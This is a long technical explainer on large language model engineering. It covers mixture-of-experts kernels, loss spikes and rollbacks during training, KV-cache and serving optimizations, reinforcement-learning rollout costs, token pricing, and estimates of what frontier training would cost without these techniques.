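Meeting the condition only makes overlap possible. To achieve the overlap, DeepSeek's engineers wrote a single fused kernel that divides the experts into small groups. While the chip computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. In tests on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the fused kernel. With very small batches, such as when generating text for reinforcement learning, the speedup reached 1.96 times, close to the factor of two that is the most overlap alone can give.

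### One idea or years of repairs

Shazeer and colleagues deserve credit for more than the layer itself. Their 2017 paper also had the first balancing losses and the pooled batches, and they built models with up to 137 billion parameters. They pointed out that wider experts do more arithmetic for each number sent over the network, which is a version of DeepSeek's bandwidth condition. Their idea built on mixtures of experts from 1991. Some of the later improvements were also algorithmic, including the finding that a router could learn with only one expert per token, which Shazeer and colleagues had thought unlikely.

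The long delay had other causes besides engineering. Dense models kept improving, and at least Google could train large MoE models well before most others used them. Zoph and colleagues cite a 2021 Google MoE model that matched GPT-3 on some tests and took a third of the energy to train. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017, 2021 and 2022 papers, so much of the early experience was in one place.

But the 2017 paper alone would not have been enough to train a large MoE transformer reliably. The 32-expert model diverged in BF16 until its router moved to FP32, and Switch-XXL was unstable even with that fix. Meta rejected the MoE design for Llama 3 for the sake of stability. By the model's release in 2024, the FP32 router and the z-loss had been public for more than two years and MegaBlocks for well over a year. These fixes evidently did not remove the risk for a company planning its largest run, and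 DeepSeek's trouble with V4 suggests that Meta's caution was reasonable.

The original idea reduced the arithmetic, and later work made that saving usable in the largest models. Their effects are hard to separate. MegaBlocks' advantage over dense models, for example, depends on both the 2017 layer and the 2022 kernels, so such measurements overstate what the original idea contributed on its own.

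## Loss spikes and the know-how of keeping a run stable

Dense models, which have no router, can also become unstable. In a healthy run the loss falls slowly, with small fluctuations. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. The loss may recover within a few steps, or the run may diverge, meaning that the model stops improving and engineers have to return to an earlier checkpoint. Engineers had to deal with spikes in very large runs before anyone could explain them, and there are now several competing explanations.

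### What engineers do after a spike

When Google trained PaLM, a large language model from 2022, its engineers responded to spikes by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the data around the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Google team found the same batches did not cause a spike when training started from a different checkpoint. A spike therefore seems to require both particular data and a model in a vulnerable state.

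Chen and colleagues got similar results with small models. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes only delayed the next ones. Ignoring high-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

Meta's engineers intervened more often when they trained OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, on 992 A100 chips. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Those restarts were due to hardware failures, but the loss also diverged repeatedly, and the engineers tried several changes while the run was under way:

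| Change during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each update) and restart from an earlier checkpoint | Training recovered |
| Shrink any gradient longer than 0.3, instead of 1.0 | More stable early in training |
| Replace Adam with plain gradient descent | Progress soon stalled, so they switched back |
| Reset the loss-scaling factor | Helped after some divergences |
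| Install a newer version of Megatron | Smaller activations and higher throughput |

The engineers also had to decide how far back to restart. OPT's weights were in FP16, so training used automatic loss scaling. When training diverged, the scaling factor tended to collapse towards zero and the final layer's activations tended to shoot up. The team therefore looked for checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. Meta published the logbook of these decisions along with its code.

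### Attention scores that grow too large

One explanation is that the attention scores grow too large. They are products of queries and keys, so if both double in size during training, the scores quadruple. As the scores grow, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 27% and 73%, but scores of 10 and 20 give the second token more than 99.99%. The weights then barely respond to changes in the scores, and the layer has trouble learning.

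Other researchers had encountered this problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. Training failed at lower learning rates in larger models, so a rate that is safe in a small trial can ruin a large run.

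If this explanation is right, limiting the scores should help. Query-key normalization does so by rescaling queries and keys to a standard length before multiplying them. For heads of size 128, the score then can't exceed √128, or about 11.3, unless the model learns an additional scale. With this change, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, 1,000 times the lowest rate in the experiments. MuonClip, the optimizer the Chinese company Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K2 model, instead scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys when attention scores exceed a limit.

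Wortsman and colleagues also showed that engineers can predict this problem. They predicted from the growth of the scores in smaller models that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training it. However, they studied slow divergence and excluded sudden spikes.

### Rounding in the output layer

The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores can drift too. Wortsman and colleagues saw them become very negative late in the training of a model with only 2.4 million parameters. PaLM's developers had already remedied this drift with a z-loss on the output scores, which works like the one Zoph and colleagues used for routers, and it also worked in the small models.

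Adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output, so a drift shared by all of them should do no harm. Chen and colleagues traced the damage to BF16 rounding, which loses small differences between large scores, just as it does in a router.

The drift comes from Adam. For each input to the output layer, the gradients across the vocabulary add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the correct answer each add up to 1. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6. Plain gradient descent would leave the average of the three weights unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which varies with how common the token is. If the typical sizes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the results are 3, 1 and −1, which add up to 3, so the average changes.

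To test the role of rounding, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varied the precision of the output layer. Models that both stored this layer's weights and did its calculations in BF16 failed first. Those that calculated in BF16 but kept FP32 master weights, the usual arrangement, failed later. With the whole layer in FP32, all five runs remained stable, even though the scores still grew. This is good evidence that rounding turns a harmless drift into a failure, at least in small models at high learning rates.

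These failures can appear late in training. One model with 404 million parameters seemed stable for most of a 96-billion-token run before its loss rose and never recovered. A short trial would not have revealed this problem or the FP8 failure at Apertus.

Using FP32 for the output layer is the most direct fix, but it is slow and doubles the memory for the scores. The researchers found three cheaper ones:

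- adding a z-loss;
- subtracting the average output vector after every update;
- training the output layer with plain gradient descent and momentum, which doesn't rescale each weight separately.

All three kept the rounding error small and prevented the failures in five runs each.

### Adam's slow reaction

The optimizer itself is a plausible cause of sudden loss spikes that disappear again, which differ somewhat from slow divergence and late failure. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that Adam can reach a state in which its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. They support this with observations from Meta's training runs on models of 7 to 546 billion parameters.

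Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, describe how this might happen. Let g be the gradient of a weight, m the running average of g, v the running average of g², and η the learning rate. Apart from small corrections, Adam computes:

v_new = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

change in the weight = −η × m / √v_new

The constant β₂ determines how long old gradients affect v. Suppose there is no momentum, v has settled at 1, and the gradient suddenly grows from 1 to 10. With β₂ = 0.999, v rises only to 1.1, so the step is about 9.5 times as large as before. With β₂ = 0.95, v rises to 5.95 and the step is only 4.1 times as large.

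A spike can develop even without an unusual batch. Picture a weight near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ. Without momentum, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by:

1 − ηλ / √v

When training goes well, gradients shrink and v shrinks with them, which makes the steps relatively larger. Once ηλ / √v exceeds 2, each step lands further up the opposite side of the valley than it started. The gradients then grow, but v keeps falling for a while because old values still dominate it. The loss comes down again only after v has caught up.

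Bai and colleagues showed that Adam produces spikes even on the loss θ²/2, whose curvature is constant, at learning rates that cause none with plain gradient descent. In a transformer with 10 million parameters, all seven spikes came when the curvature along the gradient stayed above the threshold for several steps. Brief crossings don't seem to be enough to cause a spike. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured curvatures 5–14% above the threshold in some directions, without divergence, in a small transformer trained with plain gradient descent.

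Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in a model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. It may also prevent some spikes in large models, but it does not prevent all of them. OPT-175B used a β₂ of 0.95, well below the common default of 0.999, and still diverged repeatedly.

These explanations are compatible, since a run can fail in more than one way. Two of them involve Adam, which causes drift in the output layer in one and oversized steps in the other. The controlled experiments used small models, often at learning rates far above normal, so it is still uncertain which mechanism caused the instability in PaLM or OPT.

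### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

The best public record of spikes in large runs comes from *K2-Horizon*, whose developers released the training logs of all six models. They also proposed a consistent way to count spikes. For each step, their program takes the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run and the typical distance of the loss from that median. It then computes:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × typical distance)

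A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example from the largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.89 to 1.07, which gave a z of about 15.

The program also counts spikes on branches that the team later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint. These spikes don't appear in the final loss curve. A rollback in the table means going back more than 250 steps. The largest model was trained in two phases with different data.

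| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of spikes in the first 40% | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, mixture of experts, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
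| 375B, mixture of experts, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The largest model was the least stable, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 7B model needed far more rollbacks than the 32B one. The team's new form of normalization, which limits how large any single activation can become, doesn't explain it either. The report credits this normalization with substantially improving stability, but the 7B model used it and still had 509 spikes.

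Most spikes were harmless, but the worst could ruin a run. Half of the spikes in the final run of phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, and training simply continued. On one discarded branch, however, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

Spikes occurred throughout training in every model except the smallest. That model's learning rate fell steadily during the run, while the others' rates stayed constant after a short warm-up. The team suspects that the constant rate allowed late spikes. The team's previous model, K2-V2, also had a falling rate, and nearly all its spikes came early. This supports the idea, although the models differed in other ways too.

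Engineers commonly monitor the length of the gradient, but it gave little warning of spikes. An increase of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect, and the team thinks the late rise may already be part of the spike. The curvature measure of Bai and colleagues might do better, but it takes a lot of computation for models much larger than 200 million parameters.

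Software handled much of the response to loss spikes. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the recent losses of the largest model. If ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, the monitor restarted training from a checkpoint just before the jump. Engineers had to choose these thresholds for that run.

Near step 199,555, however, the loss jumped from 0.9 to 18, and restarting from step 199,500 didn't help. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes followed. The monitor restarted training from step 200,500 more than 40 times before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. The team deliberately let the monitor keep retrying the same checkpoint, because an engineer can recognize a bad checkpoint from repeated failures and then decide how far to go back.

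A wrong decision wastes some compute, but not much. The largest model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps of 33.6 million tokens each, or about 140 billion tokens, slightly less than 1% of its 15.1 trillion pre-training tokens. One rollback of the 7B model discarded 22,124 steps, about 2% of its run.

### Hyper-connections and their missing constraint

Sometimes instability prevents developers from using a new idea at all. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so information can pass through many layers without much change. Hyper-connections replace this single stream with several parallel ones, four in DeepSeek-V4, and let the model learn how to mix them between layers:

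X_next = BX + C × layer(AX)

X holds the streams, A combines them into the layer's input, B mixes the existing streams, and C distributes the layer's output among them. Because there are few streams, this adds little arithmetic. But *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became numerically unstable when the engineers stacked many such layers.

The problem is repeated multiplication by B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. If each mixing step enlarged a signal by 10%, it would be about 335 times as large after the last layer. If each shrank it by 10%, less than 0.2% would remain.

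DeepSeek requires B to be doubly stochastic, which means that none of its entries is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. If two streams have the values 10 and 2, and B keeps 70% of each and exchanges the rest, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and neither value exceeds the old maximum. Multiplying any number of doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, so the mixing can't amplify signals however many layers there are.

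To obtain such a matrix, the software makes the entries positive by taking exponentials, then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. It repeats the divisions 20 times.

The constraint changes what the model computes, so strictly speaking, it belongs to algorithm design. It still shows how a published idea can depend on numerical work before anyone can use it in a large model. To stay stable, the V4 run also needed the two measures against spikes in its mixture-of-experts layers.

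### How much of this knowledge is on paper

Tacit knowledge is know-how that written descriptions don't fully convey. A classic example is the sociologist Harry Collins's 1974 study of laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. None of the laboratories he studied built a working one from the available written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already knew how.

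Some of the work of stabilizing a training run looks similar. Meta's engineers found out by trial and error which changes would rescue OPT, and the K2-Horizon team still needed people to judge how far to roll back the run. In April 2025, OpenAI staff similarly described a software bug that they had hunted for a long time during the GPT-4.5 run. They also estimated that a very small team could now retrain GPT-4. That could mean that OpenAI's software now handles much of what was originally difficult, so the work no longer depends on particular people. But the estimate assumed a team with OpenAI's code and experience, so it is weak evidence of how outsiders would do.

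Much of this knowledge has since become public. The z-loss began as a remedy for PaLM and is now standard in many training recipes. The K2-Horizon release includes the training code, 380 checkpoints, and logs from 58 training runs. Wortsman and colleagues made it possible to study some failures of large models without a large budget.

Learning rates show how a written rule can replace some trial and error. The K2-Horizon team found that the best rate falls with the square root of the number of active parameters. The rates it chose for its own models follow:

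learning rate ≈ (6.8 to 8.6) × 10^-4 / √(active parameters in billions)

For a model with 175 billion parameters, this gives a learning rate of 0.5–0.65 × 10^-4. OPT-175B started with a peak of 1.2 × 10^-4, about twice as high, and its engineers had to lower the rate during the run. The two projects used different architectures, data and batch sizes, so the comparison doesn't prove that OPT's initial rate caused its divergences. But it gives a team starting today a reason to try a lower rate first.

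The parallel with Collins's laboratories is therefore only partial. The K2-Horizon team, working outside the largest AI companies, finished a 375-billion-parameter model despite 40 rollbacks in pre-training. For a team with enough chips and a fairly conventional design, missing know-how seems to cause delays and wasted compute more often than outright failure. This may be too optimistic, because teams that abandon a run have less reason to publish its logs.

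Written recipes help less when developers change the design, as DeepSeek found with V4. Other teams can now copy the measures that stopped V4's loss spikes, but nobody can be sure those measures will work in a different model.

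## Inference optimization and why it also drives training

Inference means running a trained model to produce text. For years it mattered mainly because of the cost of serving users. Reinforcement learning has also made it a large part of training, because the model has to generate the text it learns from.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, as in training. During decoding, it produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass to get the next.

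Each token takes about 2N FLOP in both prefill and decoding, but decoding is far slower. The 16-bit weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 billion bytes. A server with eight H100s needs 5.2 milliseconds to read them from memory and only 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. During prefill, the chips can use each weight for thousands of tokens after reading it once, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes about 150 milliseconds. During decoding, each token depends on the one before it, so the chips have to read every weight again for each token. For a single user, they can generate at most about 190 tokens per second, and their arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

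Decoding for many users at once uses more of an H100's compute, but memory usually runs out before the batch reaches the roughly 300 tokens needed to use it fully.

### The cache of keys and values

To write a token, attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Serving software stores them in a KV cache, since computing them again would mean repeating the prefill for every new token. The cache grows with each token by:

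2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its 64 query heads share 8 key and value heads of size 128. In 16-bit numbers, that makes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB per token

A text of 8,192 tokens then needs 2.7 GB of cache. Eight H100s have about 500 GB left after storing the weights, enough for 186 such texts. If each query head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token and only 23 texts would fit.

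A model with fewer parameters can need more memory per token. With the dimensions given in *K2-Horizon*, the 32-billion-parameter model needs 262 KB per token and the 375-billion-parameter model needs 250 KB, because the smaller model has more layers.

Grouped-query attention shares keys and values among query heads. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short vector per layer for each token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. In DeepSeek-V3 this vector has 576 numbers, so 61 layers take about 70 KB per token. Both methods are architectural changes, although their purpose is to save memory.

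All requests in a batch share each read of the weights, but each request has its own cache, which the chips must read separately. With 186 requests in the batch, the chips spend 19 milliseconds per step reading caches and 5 reading weights. They generate about 7,800 tokens per second in total, 41 times as many as when serving a single user, and each user gets about 42 per second.

### Keeping the batch full

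Early serving software started a batch of requests together and waited for the longest answer to finish before starting the next batch. If four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and 60% of its capacity goes unused. Orca, a research system from 2022, introduced what engineers now call continuous batching. Its scheduler can change the batch after every token, so a waiting request immediately replaces a finished one. With a steady queue, this would raise throughput in the example by a factor of 2.5. The gain is smaller when answers have similar lengths.

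Wasted memory also kept batches small. The software could not know how long an answer would be, so it reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the maximum length. If it reserved space for 8,192 tokens and the text ended after 500, 94% of the space was wasted. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM, a serving system that borrows a solution from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, each holding a fixed number of tokens, and assigns them as the text grows. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and only the last block of a text can be partly empty. vLLM achieved two to four times the throughput of the leading systems of the time, with no effect on accuracy.

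Scattered blocks make attention kernels slower and harder to write. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) report in *vAttention* that a paged version of the FlashAttention-2 kernel was up to 37% slower in prefill and up to 12% slower in decoding than the unpaged version. FlashAttention-3 did not support paging when it came out. The larger batches that paging allows can easily make up for a 12% slowdown.

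Prefill and decoding also interfere with each other. If a prompt of 8,192 tokens arrives at the server described above, its prefill could delay everyone else's answers by about the time it takes to generate 28 tokens. Some operators therefore run the two phases on separate machines, which lets them choose different chips and batch sizes for each. The prefill machine then has to send the cache to the decoding machine, which for this prompt would take 54 milliseconds over a single 400-gigabit link, or 7 milliseconds over eight links.

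Reflection instead coordinated prefill and decoding within its serving system. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the software groups prefills into waves and leaves uninterrupted time for decoding between waves.

### Several tokens per pass

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, which takes barely longer than producing one token. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary decoding from the large model.

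Suppose the draft has γ tokens and each has a chance α of acceptance. Every pass yields at least one token, because the large model supplies one itself after the last accepted token. It yields a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is:

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this gives 0.672 / 0.2 ≈ 3.4. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the speedup is 3.4 / 1.2, or about 2.8. *K2-Horizon* reports up to 2.2 times faster decoding, using small add-ons to the model to draft tokens.

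Speculative decoding helps less in large batches. With four drafted tokens per request, each pass handles five tokens per request, so about 60 requests are enough to occupy an H100's arithmetic units. Beyond that, checking drafts takes time that could have gone to other requests.

Quantizing the weights reduces how many bytes the chips have to read. Reflection tested three versions of Beam on NVIDIA's B300 chips, with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The table compares throughput when each user receives 50 tokens per second.

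| Format | Size of weights | Chips per copy | Throughput per chip | Average change on 22 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 934 GiB | 8 | 1× | – |
| FP8 | 469 GiB | 4 | 1.6× | +0.03 points |
| NVFP4 | 274 GiB | 4 | 6.0× | −0.45 points |

The 4-bit version gained more than its smaller weights alone would explain. Running each copy on four chips instead of eight accounts for a factor of 1.43. The rest presumably comes from smaller weights, faster 4-bit arithmetic and larger batches. At 100 tokens per second per user, the gain over BF16 fell to 4.2 times.

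### DeepSeek-V4 at one million tokens

Long texts increase both the compute needed for attention and the memory needed for the KV cache. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2, although it uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 7% of its cache.

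Most of the saving is architectural. V4's layers alternate between two kinds of attention:

- One kind compresses every 4 tokens into a single entry. A fast search then selects 1,024 of the resulting 250,000 entries, and attention uses only those.
- The other compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the roughly 7,800 entries.

Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Unlike FlashAttention, this is approximate attention, and the model has to be trained with it. Approximate methods lost out to exact kernels on texts of a few thousand tokens, but they are more competitive at a million tokens.

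Compression makes DeepSeek V4's cache about 31 times smaller than a conventional 16-bit cache, and shorter number formats shrink it by a further factor of 1.8. Each entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value. DeepSeek stores 64 of them in BF16 and the rest in FP8, for a total of 576 bytes. An entry covers 4 tokens in one kind of layer and 128 in the other, so the cache averages about 74 bytes per token per layer. A conventional cache with 8 key and value heads of size 128 takes 4,096 bytes. V4's cache is therefore 1.8% of the conventional size, and the search index brings it to the 2% that DeepSeek reports. With every number in BF16, an entry would take 1,024 bytes, and the cache without the index would be 3.2% of the conventional size.

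The architecture still needed new serving software, because cache entries of different sizes broke the assumptions behind paged memory. DeepSeek's engineers designed the cache layout and the attention kernel together. They also store caches on disk so that requests beginning with the same text don't have to repeat its prefill. The 27% figure measures operations, but running time depends on how well this software works.

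### Rollouts as a training cost

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each problem in a batch, and software scores them, for example by running tests on code. Training then makes the better answers more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. A typical batch for a model with 32 billion parameters has about 8,000 rollouts, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025).

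For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N, so rollouts account for only about a quarter of the arithmetic. They take a much larger share of the time because decoding uses the chips poorly. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rollouts took 84% and 91% of the time when they trained 32-billion-parameter models with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 or more, the share exceeded 95%.

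Several 2026 papers report lower shares, often with smaller models. They include *SRT*, *SortedRL*, *EfficientRollout* and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, which all propose ways to make rollouts more efficient. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) surveys the field and reports its own measurements.

| Source | Model or workload | Share spent on rollouts |
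|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, code | 84% |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% |
| *SRT* | 1.5B, average of four training algorithms | 65% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B | 58–71% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer chains of thought | 58% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | 1.5B | at least 50% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers, as in ordinary use | 49% |

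Researchers who propose faster rollouts have a reason to pick settings in which rollouts dominate. The survey's shares for rollouts are among the lowest, but its answers were also shorter. Answer length clearly affects the share, and it can change during a run. In one run that He and colleagues describe, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens within 320 steps.

Doubling the speed of rollouts lets the same chips complete 1.7 times as many training steps if rollouts take 84% of training time, and 1.3 times as many if they take 50%.

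Some of the time is spent waiting for the longest answers. In a run with Llama 3.1 8B in *EfficientRollout*, 90% of the rollouts finished within 16 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. Continuous batching can't fill the empty places if the next batch has to wait for updated weights, so the chips read the whole model to generate a handful of answers. DeepSeek's fused mixture-of-experts kernel helps most with such small batches, where it can nearly double the speed. Speculative decoding also suits small batches. He et al. use a model's earlier answers to the same problem as drafts, since 75–95% of the tokens were reusable. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast.

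Reflection avoided most of the waiting by running generation and training at the same time. For Beam's main reinforcement learning run, it set aside 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training. The run produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks and occupied about 2.2 times as many chip-days as Beam's pre-training.

Running inference and training at the same time changes the training somewhat, because the model learns partly from answers that older versions of it wrote. A long answer in Beam's run could combine tokens from several versions. Reflection also found that decoding was only part of the inference work. Its agents kept receiving new text from tools, and for much of the run they read more new tokens than they wrote, even though over 94% of their input was cached.

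Serving software can also affect what a model learns. If a chip failure interrupts some rollouts and the software restarts them from the beginning, short answers are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's engineers therefore save every token as the model generates it and resume interrupted rollouts from the saved tokens. Small numerical differences between the generation and training programs can matter too, because the two may assign different probabilities to the same token. DeepSeek wrote kernels that give identical results in both.

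The cost of generation thus determines how much reinforcement learning a company can afford, and also how long its models can reason for users. At 42 tokens per second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about four minutes. The effect of faster generation on capability is less certain. Reflection says Beam kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off, but this is the developer's own account of a single run. Of the 80 methods Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported gains in both the speed of rollouts and the amount learned from them. Both matter because a faster method saves nothing if the model needs proportionally more rollouts to reach the same level.

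### What falling token prices can show

Falling prices for AI-generated text seem to offer a simple measure of this engineering. A provider's price per token depends on three things:

price = cost of a chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour × (1 + markup)

At the hypothetical rate of $2 per chip-hour, the eight H100s above cost $16 an hour. Serving one user at a time, they would produce a million tokens of Llama 3 70B for about $23. With 186 users, the cost falls to about $0.57, while a version of the model without shared keys and values would cost about $4.60. Nearly all of the drop from $23 to $4.60 comes from batching, which is systems engineering. The remaining factor of eight, from $4.60 to $0.57, comes from sharing keys and values, which is a change in architecture.

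Published prices don't separate the causes as cleanly, because the price of a given level of performance also falls when a smaller model reaches it or when newer chips lower costs. The base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with 13 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion. That would cut the weight arithmetic per token to about a third even with unchanged serving software.

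Prices can exaggerate progress when a provider sells below cost to attract customers, or hide it when the provider keeps the savings from better software as profit. Competition usually pushes prices towards costs, but even in a competitive market, a price cut may only reflect a smaller margin.

Prices for one open model are better evidence, because many companies can serve the same weights and a price drop can't come from switching to a smaller model. These prices still depend on chips, electricity and how steadily customers keep the servers busy, as well as on software. The cleanest test holds the model, the chip and the speed per user constant and measures throughput, as Reflection did for Beam's number formats. Cheaper tokens also don't always mean cheaper answers. If the price per token falls by a factor of ten and a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs the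 same.

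## What frontier training would cost without this engineering

Without this engineering, some training runs would cost more and others would be impossible. Memory limits alone would rule out the largest models. If training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a developer who couldn't split a model among chips could train one with at most 5 billion parameters on an H100. Llama 3.1 405B is 81 times that size.

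With failures, a run can go from expensive to impossible quite suddenly. If failures strike at random every T hours on average, and a run needs L uninterrupted hours to reach its next save, the expected time to get there is:

T × (e^(L/T) − 1)

Llama 3's training was interrupted about every 3.1 hours. At that rate, each hour of progress would take 1.2 hours if the run saved hourly, and each day of progress would take about ten months if it saved daily.

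Hans Gundlach suggests in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that much of the work on attention kernels and parallelism does more to make larger models practical than to make small ones cheaper. An estimate of extra cost therefore captures only the part of engineering's contribution that can be calculated.

### A cost ladder for one run

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100s in a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, this takes:

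3.8 × 10^25 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 27 million chip-hours

If the run makes progress 90% of the time, the developer pays for about 30 million H100-hours. The table uses a price of $3 per H100-hour, based on the $24 an hour that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives for a server with eight H100s in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Chip-hours of computing | Chip-hours paid for | Cost |
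|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix units, 40% utilization, running 90% of the time | 27 million | 30 million | $89 million |
| FP32 on the chip's ordinary cores | 394 million | 438 million | $1.3 billion |
| 21% utilization | 750 million | 834 million | $2.5 billion |
| Running 50% of the time | 750 million | 1,500 million | $4.5 billion |

The three steps multiply the cost by 15, 1.9 and 1.8, or about 50 in all. The first assumes that the ordinary cores, which peak at 67 trillion FP32 operations per second, also reach 40% of their peak. The second uses the utilization that Google's PaLM team estimated for GPT-3. The third uses a figure close to the earlier 44% for a 100,000-chip cluster that takes 10 minutes to recover from each failure.

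### Why the factor of 50 misleads

Most of the gain in the first step comes from hardware. An H100's matrix units have a mode called TF32, which rounds FP32 numbers to 10 mantissa bits before multiplying them and runs at about 495 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's circuits therefore account for a factor of 7.4, and moving from TF32 to 16 bits accounts for only a factor of 2. FP32 on ordinary cores was also an unlikely choice by the time developers trained models of this size. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) notes that mixed precision was used in every entry with an accelerator in the December 2018 first round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality.

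The steps also affect one another. On its ordinary cores, an H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, so it needs only 20 operations per byte to stay busy, instead of 295. Standard attention does about 32 per byte in FP32, so memory would no longer limit its speed, and FlashAttention would save little time. Slower arithmetic also leaves more time to overlap communication with computation. Utilization of 21% is therefore probably too low an estimate for a run on these cores.

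Failures have the opposite effect. On Meta's 16,384 chips, the run in the last row would take more than ten years. Finishing it in the 75 days of the first row would take about 830,000 chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, one of those chips would stop the run every 3.7 minutes, often before it had recovered from the previous failure. The run would then be impossible rather than just more expensive.

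No developer would have paid $4.5 billion for this model, so the realistic alternative was a smaller and weaker one. At the costs in the last row, $89 million buys about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.4 times what GPT-3 took. That is enough to train a model with 57 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens, using the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. A cost factor can't measure how much weaker the smaller model would have been.

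### Newer software on the same chips

A better test is to keep the hardware fixed and measure how much faster new software trains the same model. The first two rounds of MLPerf allow this comparison because they were six months apart and used the same underlying hardware. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the best results for 16-chip systems were on average 1.3 times as fast in the second round as in the first. Part of the gain came from rule changes, such as allowing a different optimizer for large batches.

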